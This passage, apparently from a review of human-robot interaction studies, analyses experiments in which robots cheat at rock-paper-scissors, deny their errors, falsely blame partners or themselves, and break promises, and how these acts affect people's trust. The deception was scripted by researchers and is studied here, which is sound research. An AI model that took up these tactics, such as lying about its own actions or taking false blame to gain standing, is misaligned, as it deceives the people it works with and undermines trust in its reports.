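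It is also unclear whether human-like signs protect trust. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 50 people became more suspicious when a humanoid robot made errors, especially if it was expressive. They add in a Robohub account of the same work that errors damaged trust whether or not the robot was expressive. Errors are not lies, but this is still a reason to doubt that a fearful face would make people more forgiving.

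The proposal has a further ethical problem. Esposito and colleagues suggest that if a therapy robot told white lies to encourage patients, leaked signs could preserve an ethical boundary by giving patients "subconscious signals". People can use such signals without noticing them. In *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots* (2009), Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues had 26 students guess which of 14 objects a robot had chosen. The students needed fewer questions and less time when the robot briefly glanced at its choice before answering, and those who reported noticing the glances did no better than those who did not.

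But a patient who responds to a signal without noticing it does not learn that the robot is lying, and so cannot object or ask for the truth. The patient might only feel vaguely less reassured. If the signal is strong enough to notice, the patient can object, but the lie no longer deceives them. The people most likely to miss the signals, such as children and adults with cognitive impairments, are also those Esposito and colleagues consider most vulnerable to deception. The robot would also be pretending to feel uneasy.

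Even if someone runs the Mastermind experiment as planned, it will not show whether the praise still comforts students, because none of its six measures (human-likeness, intentionality, transparency, engagement, performance and trust) covers how frustrated they felt. The workload questionnaire that Shim and Arkin used would measure this. Adding a fourth version of the robot that encouraged students without saying anything false would show whether the lie was necessary.

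## A robot that announced false results in rock-paper-scissors

Nico, a humanoid robot at Yale University built to resemble an infant, lied to win at rock-paper-scissors, whereas the balancing referee and the robot that praised wrong answers lied to help people. In *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot* (2010), Elaine Short, Justin Hart, Michelle Vu and Brian Scassellati tested whether cheating makes people see a mind in a robot. In one version of the game, Nico announced false results. In another, it changed its hand after seeing the other player's. People tended to take the false announcements for mistakes and the changed hand for deliberate cheating.

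### Three versions of a round

In rock-paper-scissors, two players show a hand gesture at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and matching gestures tie. Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) adapted Nico's procedure in a later experiment, reported in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*. In a normal round, their robot said "Let's play!", raised and lowered its hand four times to the words "rock, paper, scissors, shoot", and formed one of the three gestures. It then announced "Yes, I win!", "Aww, you win!" or "We have tied this round!"

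Two people playing rock-paper-scissors can see who won without an announcement. Nico announced the results anyway, acting as both player and referee, which gave it an opportunity to lie.

Each person played 20 rounds against one version of Nico. Hart, in *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, explains that the cheating versions claimed three rounds that Nico had really lost or tied. In the verbal cheat, Nico left its hand as it was and announced that it had won. In the action cheat, it changed its hand to the winning gesture and made the same announcement. Suppose that a person shows paper and Nico shows rock:

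| Version | Nico's final gesture | Announced winner | Winner according to the hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play | Rock | The person | The person |
| Verbal cheat | Rock | Nico | The person |
| Action cheat | Scissors | Nico | Nico |

The experiment compared a false announcement alone with the same announcement backed by altered evidence. After a verbal cheat, the hands still showed that the announcement was false. In an action cheat, the robot changed its gesture so that the hands supported the announcement, and only someone who had seen the change could object.

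Esposito and colleagues describe the verbal cheat slightly differently, as Nico misreporting its move. Hart's version is probably right, since Hart helped run the experiment. The difference matters because a person who hears "I win" could think that Nico misread their hand, lost track of its own, or applied the rules incorrectly.

One of the four researchers operated Nico out of sight, a common method that roboticists call the Wizard of Oz technique. The false announcements therefore came from a human's decision to cheat, and not from the robot or its software, as some people believed. Anyone who suspected a deliberate lie was right about the intent.

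Esposito and colleagues report a sample of 73 university students but do not say how many remained in the analysis after exclusions. If all 73 did, each version had about 24 players, which is enough to reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

### How people described the two cheats

Short and colleagues counted the words people spoke to the robot during the game and afterwards gave them a questionnaire. People first answered open questions, such as how they would describe the robot's behaviour, how well it had played and whether they would like to play with it again. They then rated their own feelings and the robot's traits, such as fairness and honesty.

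According to Esposito and colleagues, people who saw the verbal cheat more often explained it as a mistake, a classification error, or a flaw in the robot's design or programming. People who saw the action cheat typically thought that Nico wanted to win and had planned how to do it. Consistent with this, they used more active verbs relative to passive ones than either of the other groups.

The verb measure may slightly exaggerate the contrast. People would naturally describe a changed hand as "it changed its hand," whether or not they think the robot meant to do it, but they can easily describe a wrong result without mentioning the robot. The open answers are better evidence because they include people's own explanations of what went wrong.

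People judged Nico's character more harshly after the action cheat than after the verbal one. Esposito and colleagues add that people were much more likely to attribute negative traits to the robot when they had clearly identified its behaviour as cheating. Their judgments may therefore have depended on how they interpreted the cheat rather than on whether Nico used its voice or its hand. If so, the few who recognised the false announcement as a lie would have judged Nico just as severely. Comparing only the people in each group who called the behaviour cheating would test this, though the verbal-cheat group might contain too few of them.

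Ratings of fairness and honesty distinguished the two cheats less clearly. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, report that both groups of cheated players rated the interaction as less fair and less honest than the honest group did. A game in which every mistake favours the same player is unfair even if nobody intends it. Calling a mistake dishonest seems odd, but people may have given lower honesty ratings simply because they heard something untrue.

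### Why a spoken lie can look like an error

The most obvious explanation is that people expect robots to misread things, and a misread hand would produce the same false announcement as a lie. It is much harder to think of a fault that would make a robot swap rock for scissors just after its opponent has shown paper. Players in ShakeTime! who grew suspicious of the referee also tended to think it was malfunctioning.

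All three false announcements favoured Nico, which should have been a clue that the errors were not random. As a rough illustration, suppose that wins, ties and losses are equally common and that faulty software announces one of the two wrong results at random. False wins for the robot would make up half of the errors in rounds it lost, half of those in rounds it tied and none of those in rounds it won. One error in three would therefore be a false win, and the chance of three errors all being false wins would be one in 27.

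That is fairly strong evidence against an innocent fault. But the same calculation applies to a faulty hand that slips at random into one of the other two gestures, so the pattern was equally strong evidence in both versions. People who excused one version and condemned the other must have been responding to something else. They may also have paid little attention to the pattern, since it appeared in three rounds out of 20.

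The verbal cheat was also less convincing than the ShakeTime! referee's lies, because Nico said it had won while its losing hand was in plain view. Someone who assumes that cheats try to avoid being caught therefore has reason to conclude that Nico wasn't cheating. Philosophers use the term "bald-faced lie" for a false statement that the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe, and they disagree about whether it is a lie, since it isn't meant to deceive.

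Movement may matter too. Yasuda and colleagues describe experiments from the 1940s in which the psychologist Michotte showed people simple moving shapes. When one square moved quickly away from another that was approaching it, people saw the squares as alive and as having intentions until the movement stopped. In the action cheat, Nico's hand moved towards a goal, whereas the verbal cheat involved no movement beyond that of an honest round.

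Yasuda and colleagues also draw on Korman and colleagues' idea that people explain rule-following by the rule and rule-breaking by the rule-breaker's mind. Someone puts rubbish in a bin because that is where rubbish goes, but people assume that someone who drops it in the street is lazy or doesn't care. When a machine breaks a rule, people can also conclude that it is broken. On this account, people would take a false announcement as a sign of a mind only if they had already ruled out a fault.

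### How an experiment could separate these explanations

It would be useful to have the robot name both hands before it lies, for example by saying, "You have paper and I have rock. I win." This would show that it had read the hands correctly, and its honest rounds would show that it could apply the rules. If people then called the false result cheating, they were probably more lenient before because they doubted that the robot had seen the hands correctly, and a cheat could look deliberate without movement. If they still called it a mistake, there would have to be another explanation.

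An experiment could test whether the lie is too blatant to look like one by having both players lower their hands before the robot announces the result. The person would then have to check the robot's claim against memory, as they might with a human cheat. If blatancy makes people forgiving, they should be less forgiving of this version, provided they still notice the false result.

The experiment would also need cheats that help the person. The robot could announce that it had lost a round it won, or change a winning gesture to a losing one. If movement alone makes a cheat look deliberate, people should see intention in the changed gesture whoever gains from it. If they see intention only when the robot gains, they are responding to its apparent motive. The experiment would need far more than 73 people, because the result of interest is whether two differences differ in size, which is harder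 to detect than a difference between two groups.

None of the later experiments appears to have included a robot that cheated only by announcing a false result. The evidence for the contrast between the verbal and the action cheat therefore still comes from the 2010 experiment, although the later ones help explain the reaction to the action cheat.

### Whether people notice the movement or the motive

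Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015) varied who gained from the cheat. According to Yasuda and colleagues' summary, the robot cheated in one of four ways: to win, to lose, to turn a win into a tie, or to turn a loss into a tie. Both during the game and afterwards, people were more likely to see the robot as an agent (something that acts on its own intentions) if it cheated to win than if it cheated in any other way. The cheats seem to have been physical, since Yasuda and colleagues based their procedure partly on this experiment and their own robot changed its hand gesture. If so, movement alone cannot explain the difference, because the robot moved its hand in every version.

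Litoiu and colleagues concluded that robots can set off a "cheating detector" that evolved in people to protect them from exploitation. Yasuda and colleagues mention a rival explanation, negativity bias, in which people look for an outside cause when something bad happens to them. Neither theory easily explains why people were less likely to see an agent behind the cheating when the robot turned its loss into a tie, which helps the robot and takes a win from the person. Perhaps people react strongly only when the cheating makes them lose outright.

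Yasuda and colleagues tested a third theory, which is that cheating suggests a mind because it breaks a social norm. If that were right, other kinds of bad behaviour should have the same effect. Eighty people from around Yale each played 30 rounds against a Nao, which a hidden operator controlled. For the first ten rounds it played normally. The next two times it lost, it did one of four things, depending on the group:

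- The cheating robot changed its hand to the winning gesture and said "Yes, I win!"
- The cursing robot swore and then admitted that the person had won.
- The insulting robot admitted that the person had won and added "But you still suck at this game."
- The control robot said that it needed to stretch its hand, then opened and closed it.

The cheat was therefore physical, accompanied by a spoken claim, as in Nico's action cheat. The curse and the insult were spoken but were not lies, because both robots announced the true result. The control robot is a useful comparison because it also made an extra hand movement, but it explained the movement and gained nothing from it.

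In their written answers, people described the cheating robot as an agent, and as having beliefs, intentions or desires, significantly more often than they did the control robot, which stretched. The cursing and insulting robots did not differ significantly from the control, though people did describe them as agents more often. Yasuda and colleagues conclude that only cheating leaves a lasting impression of agency, but their data do not quite establish this. They found no significant difference when they compared cheating directly with cursing and insulting, and with 20 people in each group they could have missed a moderate one.

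Ratings of fairness and honesty gave a clearer result, with people rating the cheating robot significantly lower on both than each of the other three. One player complained that the way it rigged the game was "made all the more galling by his unreadable expression and smug attitude." The player must have imagined the smugness, since a Nao's face can't move.

### Why cheating robots are more engaging

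Esposito and colleagues report that people found both cheating versions of Nico more engaging than the honest one. Hart lists higher engagement only for the action cheat, which changed its hand, and adds that people who played the honest robot were bored. The two accounts may differ because Hart's is a short summary in lecture slides. Still, the evidence that a false announcement alone makes a robot more engaging is weaker than the evidence that changing its hand does.

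The result is less impressive because the honest group was bored. Almost any surprise might have improved twenty rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a machine that always plays by the rules. The 2020 experiment partly tests this, because cursing and insults are surprising too. All three kinds of bad behaviour drew significantly more emotional reactions than the stretching did, so people certainly noticed them.

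Only the cheat got people to talk, though. Yasuda and colleagues worked out what share of each person's words fell in the two rounds with the unusual behaviour. If people had talked equally throughout the 30 rounds, the share would have been about 6.7%. The averages were:

| Robot's behaviour | Share of words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|
| Stretching its hand | 6.5% |
| Cursing | 10.1% |
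| Insulting the person | 15.1% |
| Cheating | 35.5% |

Cheating differed significantly from stretching and from cursing, but not quite from insulting (p = 0.061). The standard deviation in the cheating group was as large as the average, so some people must have protested at length while others said little or nothing.

How much word counts reveal about engagement depends on why people spoke. Short and colleagues and Yasuda and colleagues both used word counts, and the 2020 paper treats them as a sign of social engagement and, through that, of perceived agency. But a person who has just lost a round unfairly has a practical reason to speak, which is to get the score corrected. They might say "No, I had paper, so I won" even to a robot they regard as a faulty scoreboard. A robot that made errors in the person's favour would help distinguish complaints from engagement, because people would have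 less reason to complain about those errors.

Engagement also differs from enjoyment. Yasuda and colleagues found that cursing and insults amused people significantly more than cheating did, while cheating more often produced anger, confusion or surprise. Repetition may explain some of that difference, because the robot used exactly the same curse or insult both times, while the cheat depended on what the person had played.

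Esposito and colleagues point out that people noticed the cheats, unlike most of the referee's false calls in ShakeTime!, and that the cheats raised engagement despite this or because of it. A designer who wants a livelier opponent could therefore have the robot cheat openly, which is closer to teasing than to deception. But people think worse of a robot that cheats, and one that plays games in the morning and gives medicine reminders in the afternoon would have that reputation in both roles.

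### Cheating robots compared with cheating people

If people excuse a robot's false announcement because machines break down, they should be less forgiving of a human who says the same thing. None of these experiments tested that directly. Ullman and colleagues came closest, by comparing a human and a robot who cheated in the same way at Battleship, a game in which players hide ships on a grid and try to hit each other's by calling out positions.

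They recruited 200 people online and analysed 179. Each person watched two short videos of a player called Kevin, who was a human for some viewers and a Nao robot for others. In one video Kevin played honestly. In the other, when the opponent called out a shot that would have hit, Kevin moved the ship out of the way and declared the shot a miss. The cheat was both physical and verbal, but the opponent was behind a divider and heard only the false report. The viewers saw the ship move and had read a rule against moving ships, so they had little reason to think Kevin had made a mistake.

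Average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Rating | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating sharply lowered trust in both the robot and the human. The cheating robot scored higher on trustworthiness and lower on intentionality than the cheating human, so Ullman and colleagues suggest that people held the robot less accountable. The evidence for this is weak, because the honest robot was also trusted more than the honest human, and cheating lowered trust by about the same amount for each (3.3 points for the robot and 3.5 for the human, not a significant difference). Cheating raised perceived intentionality more for the human, but that difference was only marginally significant (p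 = 0.09).

Ullman and colleagues had predicted that people would rate the robot as less intelligent than the human, but people rated it as more intelligent. Cheating also made the robot seem more intelligent and the human less so. These changes were small, at 0.27 and 0.20 points, but the difference between them was significant (p = 0.01). The researchers suggest that viewers judged each player against what they expected of a human or a robot, so the same trick looks foolish in a person but impressive in a machine.

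The viewers had nothing at stake, but in a partial replication of the rock-paper-scissors work in 2019, people played the game themselves, against either a robot or a human who cheated. The cheating again seems to have been physical. People reacted with hostility to the robot's cheating but not to the human's, and they found playing with the robot more uncomfortable. They may not have disapproved of the robot more, though. Accusing a stranger of cheating is embarrassing, so people may have been angry with the human but too polite to show it.

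### When the machine has no hand to show

A person playing rock-paper-scissors against a voice assistant has to trust the machine much more than a person playing Nico did. Nico's opponent could look at its hand, but an assistant without a body has to report its own move. The person can't see whether that report is false, or tell whether the assistant chose its move before or after learning theirs.

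In *Robots Playing Fair?*, Biswas and Murray (2025) had 71 people play against Pepper or Amazon's Alexa. People trusted Pepper significantly more, and its physical actions and cues contributed to a stronger sense that the game was fair. Winning or losing made no significant difference to trust. The study measured whether people thought the machine had cheated, but the abstract doesn't mention programming either machine to cheat, verbally or physically, so the experiment is evidence about suspicion rather than about how people respond to a lie.

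Nico's action cheat happened in full view and worked by changing the evidence that a player would check. The greater trust in Pepper therefore does not mean that a visible hand protects people from cheating.

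## A robot that denied its mistakes and blamed its partner

In *It's not my fault!* (2017), Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb tested a more personal lie than Nico's false announcements, which made its opponents lose a round. Their humanoid robot denied its own mistake and blamed the person working with it. People then trusted it less, but they had also just seen it fail and heard it accuse them, so it is unclear how much the lie itself contributed. Experiments in which robots and virtual agents blamed people or themselves, sometimes unfairly, partly answer this question.

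### Fourteen people and a trust game

The study involved 14 adults aged 18 to 30 in the Netherlands. According to Esposito and colleagues, the researchers used a trust game, ratings of trustworthiness and the Godspeed questionnaire to compare each person's responses before and after the robot denied its fault. Esposito and colleagues do not describe the shared task or the mistake, though both matter, because people forgive a small mistake more easily than a serious one.

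In an invented example of the trust game, a person starts with 10 tokens, and the experimenter triples whatever the person gives to the robot. The person gives 6 tokens before the lie and 2 after it.

| | Tokens given | Tokens the robot receives | Person's total if the robot returns half | Person's total if the robot returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lie | 6 | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| After the lie | 2 | 6 | 11 | 8 |

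A person who gives 2 tokens instead of 6 ends up with 2 fewer tokens if the robot is fair and 4 more if it isn't. If those are the only possibilities, giving 6 earns more on average only when the chance of a fair robot is above two in three. A person who cuts their gift may therefore have become less confident that the robot will treat them fairly. They may instead be annoyed and want the robot to have less, or be reacting to what it returned the first time.

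In the real experiment, people gave significantly fewer tokens after the robot denied its fault and blamed them. They also rated it significantly less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible. Their ratings of its intelligence and human-likeness did not change significantly.

"Friendly" and "kind" are on the Godspeed questionnaire's likeability scale, but "responsible" is on its intelligence scale, with "competent" and "knowledgeable". People seem to have rated the robot lower for avoiding responsibility without concluding that it was stupid. This interpretation is plausible, but with 14 people the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller change in perceived intelligence.

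In Esposito and colleagues' summary grid, the down arrow for trust after self-serving lies about external matters rests on these 14 people alone.

### The lie, the accusation and the error

The robot's mistake could have lowered trust even if the robot had not lied. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* describes an experiment in which people trusted robots less, and enjoyed working with them less, when the robots made errors. The experiment varied how polite the robots were and whether they made errors, but not whether they told the truth.

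An accusation can also do damage even if it is true, because people dislike hearing that they did something badly and may hold it against the speaker. If they recognise that the accusation is a lie, they have a further reason to distrust the robot, because they learn that it will make false statements when that suits its purpose.

A before-and-after comparison measures all of these effects together, along with any change that comes from playing the trust game a second time. To separate them, Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb would have needed more groups. The robot could have made the same mistake and said nothing in one group, denied the mistake without blaming anyone in another, and accused people of mistakes they really had made in a third.

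It also matters whether people believed the accusation. When partners share a task, it isn't always obvious who caused a failure, and some people blame themselves without prompting. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), participants instructed "Laundrobot", a helper presented as a robot, which made deliberate errors. Some apologised to it, and some suspected their own instructions had caused the problem. Such people might believe a false accusation. They could still like the robot less afterwards, but they would be reacting to criticism they thought was fair rather than to a lie.

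### The same sentence, true or false

In *I think you are doing a bad job!*, van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) had a robot say the same accusing sentence to people who had seen different scores, to study the accusation separately from whether it was true. They recruited 60 people aged 18 to 27 on a university campus. Each played a game with a Pepper robot while a hidden experimenter controlled what it said. The participants thought they were competing against other human-robot teams for a gift card.

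In the first round, the person and Pepper took turns counting the objects in ten pictures. A laptop then showed that the team had come sixth, whatever the players had done. It also showed a score for each player, and the researchers decided in advance whether the person or Pepper would appear to have done worse. Pepper then blamed either itself or the person, which gave four conditions with 15 people in each:

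| Lower score on the screen | Pepper says "I think I am doing a bad job" | Pepper says "I think you are doing a bad job" |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper's | True self-blame | False accusation |
| The person's | False self-blame | True accusation |

In the second round, the players had to decide whether each of five images contained more black or more white. Pepper contradicted the person on four of them, and the person then entered a final answer. The researchers measured trust first by how often people switched to Pepper's answer, and then with a questionnaire that separated performance trust (whether the robot is reliable) from social trust (whether it has a trustworthy character).

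The results below show roughly what share of the variation in people's scores each factor explained, with the p-value in brackets.

| Measure | Whom Pepper blamed | Whether the blame was true |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to Pepper's answer | 5.8% (p = 0.068) | 0.4% (p = 0.619) |
| Performance trust | 4.0% (p = 0.135) | 0.1% (p = 0.858) |
| Social trust | 13.5% (p = 0.005) | 0.9% (p = 0.487) |
| Friendliness | 26.2% (p < 0.001) | 0.4% (p = 0.638) |
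| Human-likeness | 4.3% (p = 0.116) | 2.2% (p = 0.268) |
| Willingness to work with Pepper again | 10.8% (p = 0.012) | 3.0% (p = 0.190) |

People rated Pepper as more trustworthy in character and much friendlier when it blamed itself than when it blamed them, and they were more willing to work with it again. Whether the blame was true did not significantly affect any of the six measures. Almost everyone Pepper blamed reacted indignantly, including those who did have the lower score. When Pepper blamed itself, most people ignored the remark, though a few felt sorry for the robot and said things like "awww".

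This suggests that much of the lost trust in the 2017 experiment came from the accusation rather than its falsehood. The comparison isn't exact, because Pepper didn't make an obvious mistake and then deny it. The Pepper experiment also had no version in which the robot blamed nobody, so it shows that people preferred self-blame to an accusation, but not whether the accusation lowered trust, the self-blame raised it, or both.

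The study also doesn't prove that truth is unimportant. A comparison of 30 people with 30 others is likely to miss differences smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also didn't ask people who they thought Pepper had blamed, or whether they had noticed that the blame was false. The scores were on the screen, but offended participants may not have checked them.

Those who did check may have thought Pepper had misread the screen, just as people who heard Nico's false announcements tended to assume a mistake. Van der Hoorn and colleagues describe the false accusation as lying, but suggest instead that it had little effect because people may find it funny when a robot blames the wrong player. They suggest repeating the experiment with more at stake.

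The behavioural measure also has a problem, because some participants' choices show little about how the accusation affected trust. Some said afterwards that they thought Pepper had sensors that could count objects or measure colours, which is a reason to follow its answers even if it is rude. Others said they had tried to balance their own answers against the robot's, so they were switching partly out of fairness.

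### A robot that takes undeserved blame

Van der Hoorn and colleagues conclude that people seem to rate a robot especially well when it falsely blames itself, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people generally prefer robots that blame themselves. If the finding holds, it would be useful to designers, because a robot could please people and improve its own standing by falsely taking the blame.

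On two measures, the effect of truth seemed to depend on whom Pepper blamed. People tended to find the robot friendlier when its self-blame was false, though the interaction was not quite significant (p = 0.056). They also found it more human-like when it falsely blamed itself or truthfully accused its partner than in the other two conditions (p = 0.038). Social trust showed no such pattern (p = 0.767), so there is no sign that people trusted the robot's character more when it took undeserved blame than when it took deserved blame.

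People may simply have rated Pepper as more human-like when it had outscored them, since false self-blame and true accusation are the two conditions in which the person had the lower score. This design cannot separate that explanation from an effect of truth that reverses depending on whom Pepper blames, because both rest on the same comparison between conditions. Two extra groups that saw the same scores but heard no blame would show whether the scores were enough to produce the effect.

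When the researchers averaged over both kinds of blame, whether Pepper told the truth had almost no effect on how friendly it seemed. So if false self-blame made Pepper seem friendlier than true self-blame, a false accusation must have made it seem less friendly than a true one by about the same amount. People may therefore mind a false accusation more than a true one after all, but the sample is too small to be sure.

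A robot that always takes the blame could also do harm outside the laboratory, because someone who keeps making the same mistake needs to hear about it. Van der Hoorn and colleagues point out that blame could not improve performance in their game, since the rankings were fixed. In a warehouse or a hospital, a robot that covered for its partner could be pleasant to work with while the partner's errors continued.

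People may also tire of a robot that blames itself. In *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp discuss two earlier experiments in which people preferred a robot that blamed itself, even over one that blamed the whole team, but trust did not differ significantly between the types of blame. One explanation they mention is that people do not trust a robot that constantly apologises, whereas Pepper blamed itself only once.

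### Sam, a virtual agent with an excuse

Buchholz and colleagues studied blame using Sam, a virtual character on a computer screen. Thirty-six people each played a Tetris-like puzzle game with Sam. The partners took turns placing blocks and tried to fill enough lines to reach a top-ten list, which the researchers had set up so that every team failed. Sam also made the game harder by always moving first and taking the U-shaped block, which left the person with the T-shaped one.

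In half of the conditions, Sam criticised itself during the game and looked regretful. At the end it said it was "somehow responsible", explained that it had caught a virus and couldn't concentrate, apologised, and promised that this would not happen again. In the other half, Sam criticised the person, looked angry and ended with "Now it is your fault that we lost!"

The version of Sam that blamed its partner made a false accusation, since no arrangement of blocks would have got the team onto the list. The version that blamed itself was closer to the truth, because its choice of blocks did make the game harder, but there was no virus.

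People rated the self-blaming Sam much more trustworthy than the accusing version (3.81 compared with 2.55 on a five-point scale) and were much keener to play with it again (4.00 compared with 2.33). The trustworthiness scale included the words "honest" and "truthful", so the invented virus evidently did the agent little harm, perhaps because people took it as a joke. Ratings of competence hardly differed, which fits the 2017 experiment, where the robot seemed less kind but no less intelligent.

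People whom Sam blamed reported more shame, annoyance and indignation, and less camaraderie, than people who played with the version that blamed itself. They also reported more relief, possibly because the game and Sam's comments were over.

Buchholz and colleagues measured trust through behaviour in the Give-Some Dilemma, a relative of the trust game. The person and Sam each have four coins and decide at the same time how many to give the other. Each coin doubles in value when it changes hands, so the pair earns most if both give everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own coins. People gave the self-blaming Sam about one coin more than the accusing Sam (averages of 3.47 and 2.50), but the difference was not statistically significant. The spread of the answers is too wide for a scale from 0 to 4 coins, so the researchers probably coded the choices from 1 to 5, which would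 make the true averages one coin lower.

Besides blaming itself, the self-blaming Sam apologised, gave an excuse, made a promise and looked sad instead of angry. Any of these differences could explain why people liked it better than the accusing Sam, and Buchholz and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a version that blamed itself without trying to repair trust. The experiment by van der Hoorn and colleagues is better evidence that people respond to whom the robot blames, because Pepper's two sentences differed only in one word and its verb.

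The Sam study adds some evidence on whether people believe an agent's account of a failure. Just over half of the participants held both players responsible. Of the rest, 71%, or about 12 people, agreed with whichever version of Sam they had met about who was to blame. Some of them might have reached the same conclusion anyway, and overall, answers did not differ significantly between the two versions. Even so, a few people may have accepted responsibility for a failure that the researchers had arranged.

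### Denials, confessions and excuses in recent experiments

Research published in 2025 and 2026 has focused more on robots that deny a failure than on robots that blame their partner for it. Much of it concerns trust repair, which is what a robot says or does to regain lost trust. Denial is a standard trust-repair strategy, along with apology, explanation and promises. Some studies, such as *I don't believe you* (2019), have tested denial after a robot broke a promise.

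The results mostly favour admitting fault. In *But You Shouldn't Blame Me*, Zhang and Kyong Lee (2025) compared four responses to robot failures among 330 participants in the United States and 368 in South Korea: an apology in which the robot took responsibility, an apology that blamed an outside cause, a denial, and no attempt at repair. Outcomes were broadly similar in the two countries, but after one type of failure, which they call syntax failures, Korean participants responded significantly better to an apology that took responsibility than to a denial. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which denial sometimes did worse than saying nothing.

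That last comparison is the most relevant to the 2017 study, because a robot that stays silent has made the same error without lying about it. If people trust a robot less after a denial than after silence, the error alone cannot explain the whole loss of trust. But denial did worse than silence only in some conditions, and a robot can deny an error without blaming anyone else.

Words may not be the best way to regain trust. In the online experiment reported in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly let its partner down and then responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation, an offer of compensation or silence. Compensation worked best, increasing trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again and reducing their discomfort.

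A robot can also make a bad impression by ignoring an obvious failure. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm that failed during three of them. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram should go, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as though it had picked something up. Afterwards it ignored the failure, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the problem. People consistently rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the failure, even vaguely, than when it ignored it, particularly after the misplaced piece and the failed grip.

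Both kinds of acknowledgement included an apology, and the robot that named the problem also corrected the misplaced piece or the failed grip, so the experiment can't show that awareness alone made the difference. It does show that how much trust falls depends on what the robot does after an error. The robot in the 2017 study might therefore have kept more of people's trust by admitting its mistakes.

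The confessions in this experiment were not entirely true, either. After freezing, the robot blamed "some technical issues", but Tabatabaei and colleagues had programmed it to freeze. When it put a piece in the wrong place, it said it had made a wrong decision, though the researchers had made that decision for it. Like Pepper when it had the higher score, the robot took the blame for something that wasn't its fault. Experiments on trust repair often compare a scripted denial with a scripted confession, so people who prefer the confession are not necessarily choosing the more honest robot.

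A robot can also blame its partner while apologising. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* gives examples from earlier research of how a robot might apologise after failing to answer someone. It could take responsibility by saying "Sorry, I was too timid to ask questions", or blame the person who asked by saying "Sorry, the question was phrased too ambiguously". If the question was clear, the second apology wrongly blames the person, as the robot did in 2017, though more politely. Research cited in the paper found that apologies that took responsibility worked best after failures of logic and restored more trust after failures of competence.

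## A robot that broke a promise in a game and denied it

In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati tested a robot that promised not to use a certain move against its opponent, used it, and then either apologised or denied using it. The 82 participants, aged 18 to 32, came from Yale University and the surrounding town. They were most likely to retaliate when the robot had celebrated the move and then denied making it.

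### The game and the promise

Each person sat facing a Nao robot called Echo and played ten one-minute rounds of a shooting game against it, with a tablet for each player. Tapping the screen fired missiles at asteroids worth ten points each. In some rounds the game gave one player a power-up. The player could use it either as an "asteroid blaster", which earned 20 points for every asteroid on the screen, or to immobilise the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

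The blaster earned participants about 90 points on average, compared with 58 for immobilising Echo. Sebo and colleagues intended immobilisation to appeal mainly to people who wanted to frustrate their opponent, so they could use it as a measure of retaliation.

Before round 3, Echo said it was in both players' interests not to immobilise each other, and added, "I promise I won't immobilize you." During the round it received a power-up and immobilised the person anyway. Participants had their own power-ups in rounds 4, 6 and 9. In round 8 Echo got another power-up and chose the blaster as a gesture of goodwill.

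The researchers fixed the winner of every round in advance, and the program adjusted Echo's score to produce that result. Echo always won round 3, so breaking the promise appeared to benefit it. Participants always won the rounds in which they had a power-up, whichever option they chose, but few realised that Echo was matching their performance.

### What Echo said, and which parts were false

Echo's exclamation during round 3 presented the broken promise either as a slip (a failure of competence) or as a choice (a failure of integrity). After the round, Echo either apologised or denied what it had done. This gave four versions, with 20 or 21 people in each:

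| Version | During the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Slip, apology | "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | "I'm so sorry I immobilized you. I pushed the wrong button." Echo also accepted the blame and said it wouldn't happen again. |
| Slip, denial | "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | "I didn't push the button to immobilize you. It wasn't my fault." Echo also said it didn't know how it had happened. |
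| Choice, apology | "Yes! You're immobilized!" | "I'm so sorry I immobilized you. I promised I wouldn't, and I did." Echo also said it wouldn't happen again. |
| Choice, denial | "Yes! You're immobilized!" | "I promised I wouldn't, and I didn't." Echo also denied pushing the button and said it didn't know how it had happened. |

The promise was false in all four versions, because the researchers had programmed Echo to break it whatever the person did. The story about the wrong button was also false, since Echo had made the programmed move. The robot that apologised for a slip therefore admitted what it had done but lied about why.

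Only the robot that apologised for its choice described the events accurately. Its apology was still insincere, since a Nao doesn't feel regret. Both apologising robots kept their word that it wouldn't happen again.

Both denials were false on the natural reading. After a supposed slip, "I didn't push the button to immobilize you" could also mean that Echo had pushed the button for some other purpose, which would fit its earlier excuse. The denial by the robot that had celebrated could not be read this way, because the robot then said that it had kept its promise, after telling the person the opposite less than a minute earlier.

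### How many people retaliated

The table shows how many people immobilised Echo at their first chance, in round 4, and two ratings from a questionnaire after the game, both on a scale from 1 to 7. One is the Dyadic Trust Scale, which averages responses to eight statements about the robot's trustworthiness. The other is agreement with the statement "Echo lied to me." The two figures marked "about" do not appear in the paper but follow from other averages in it.

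| Version | Immobilised Echo in round 4 | Trust | "Echo lied to me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, apology | 3 of 21 (14.3%) | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| Slip, denial | 6 of 21 (28.6%) | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
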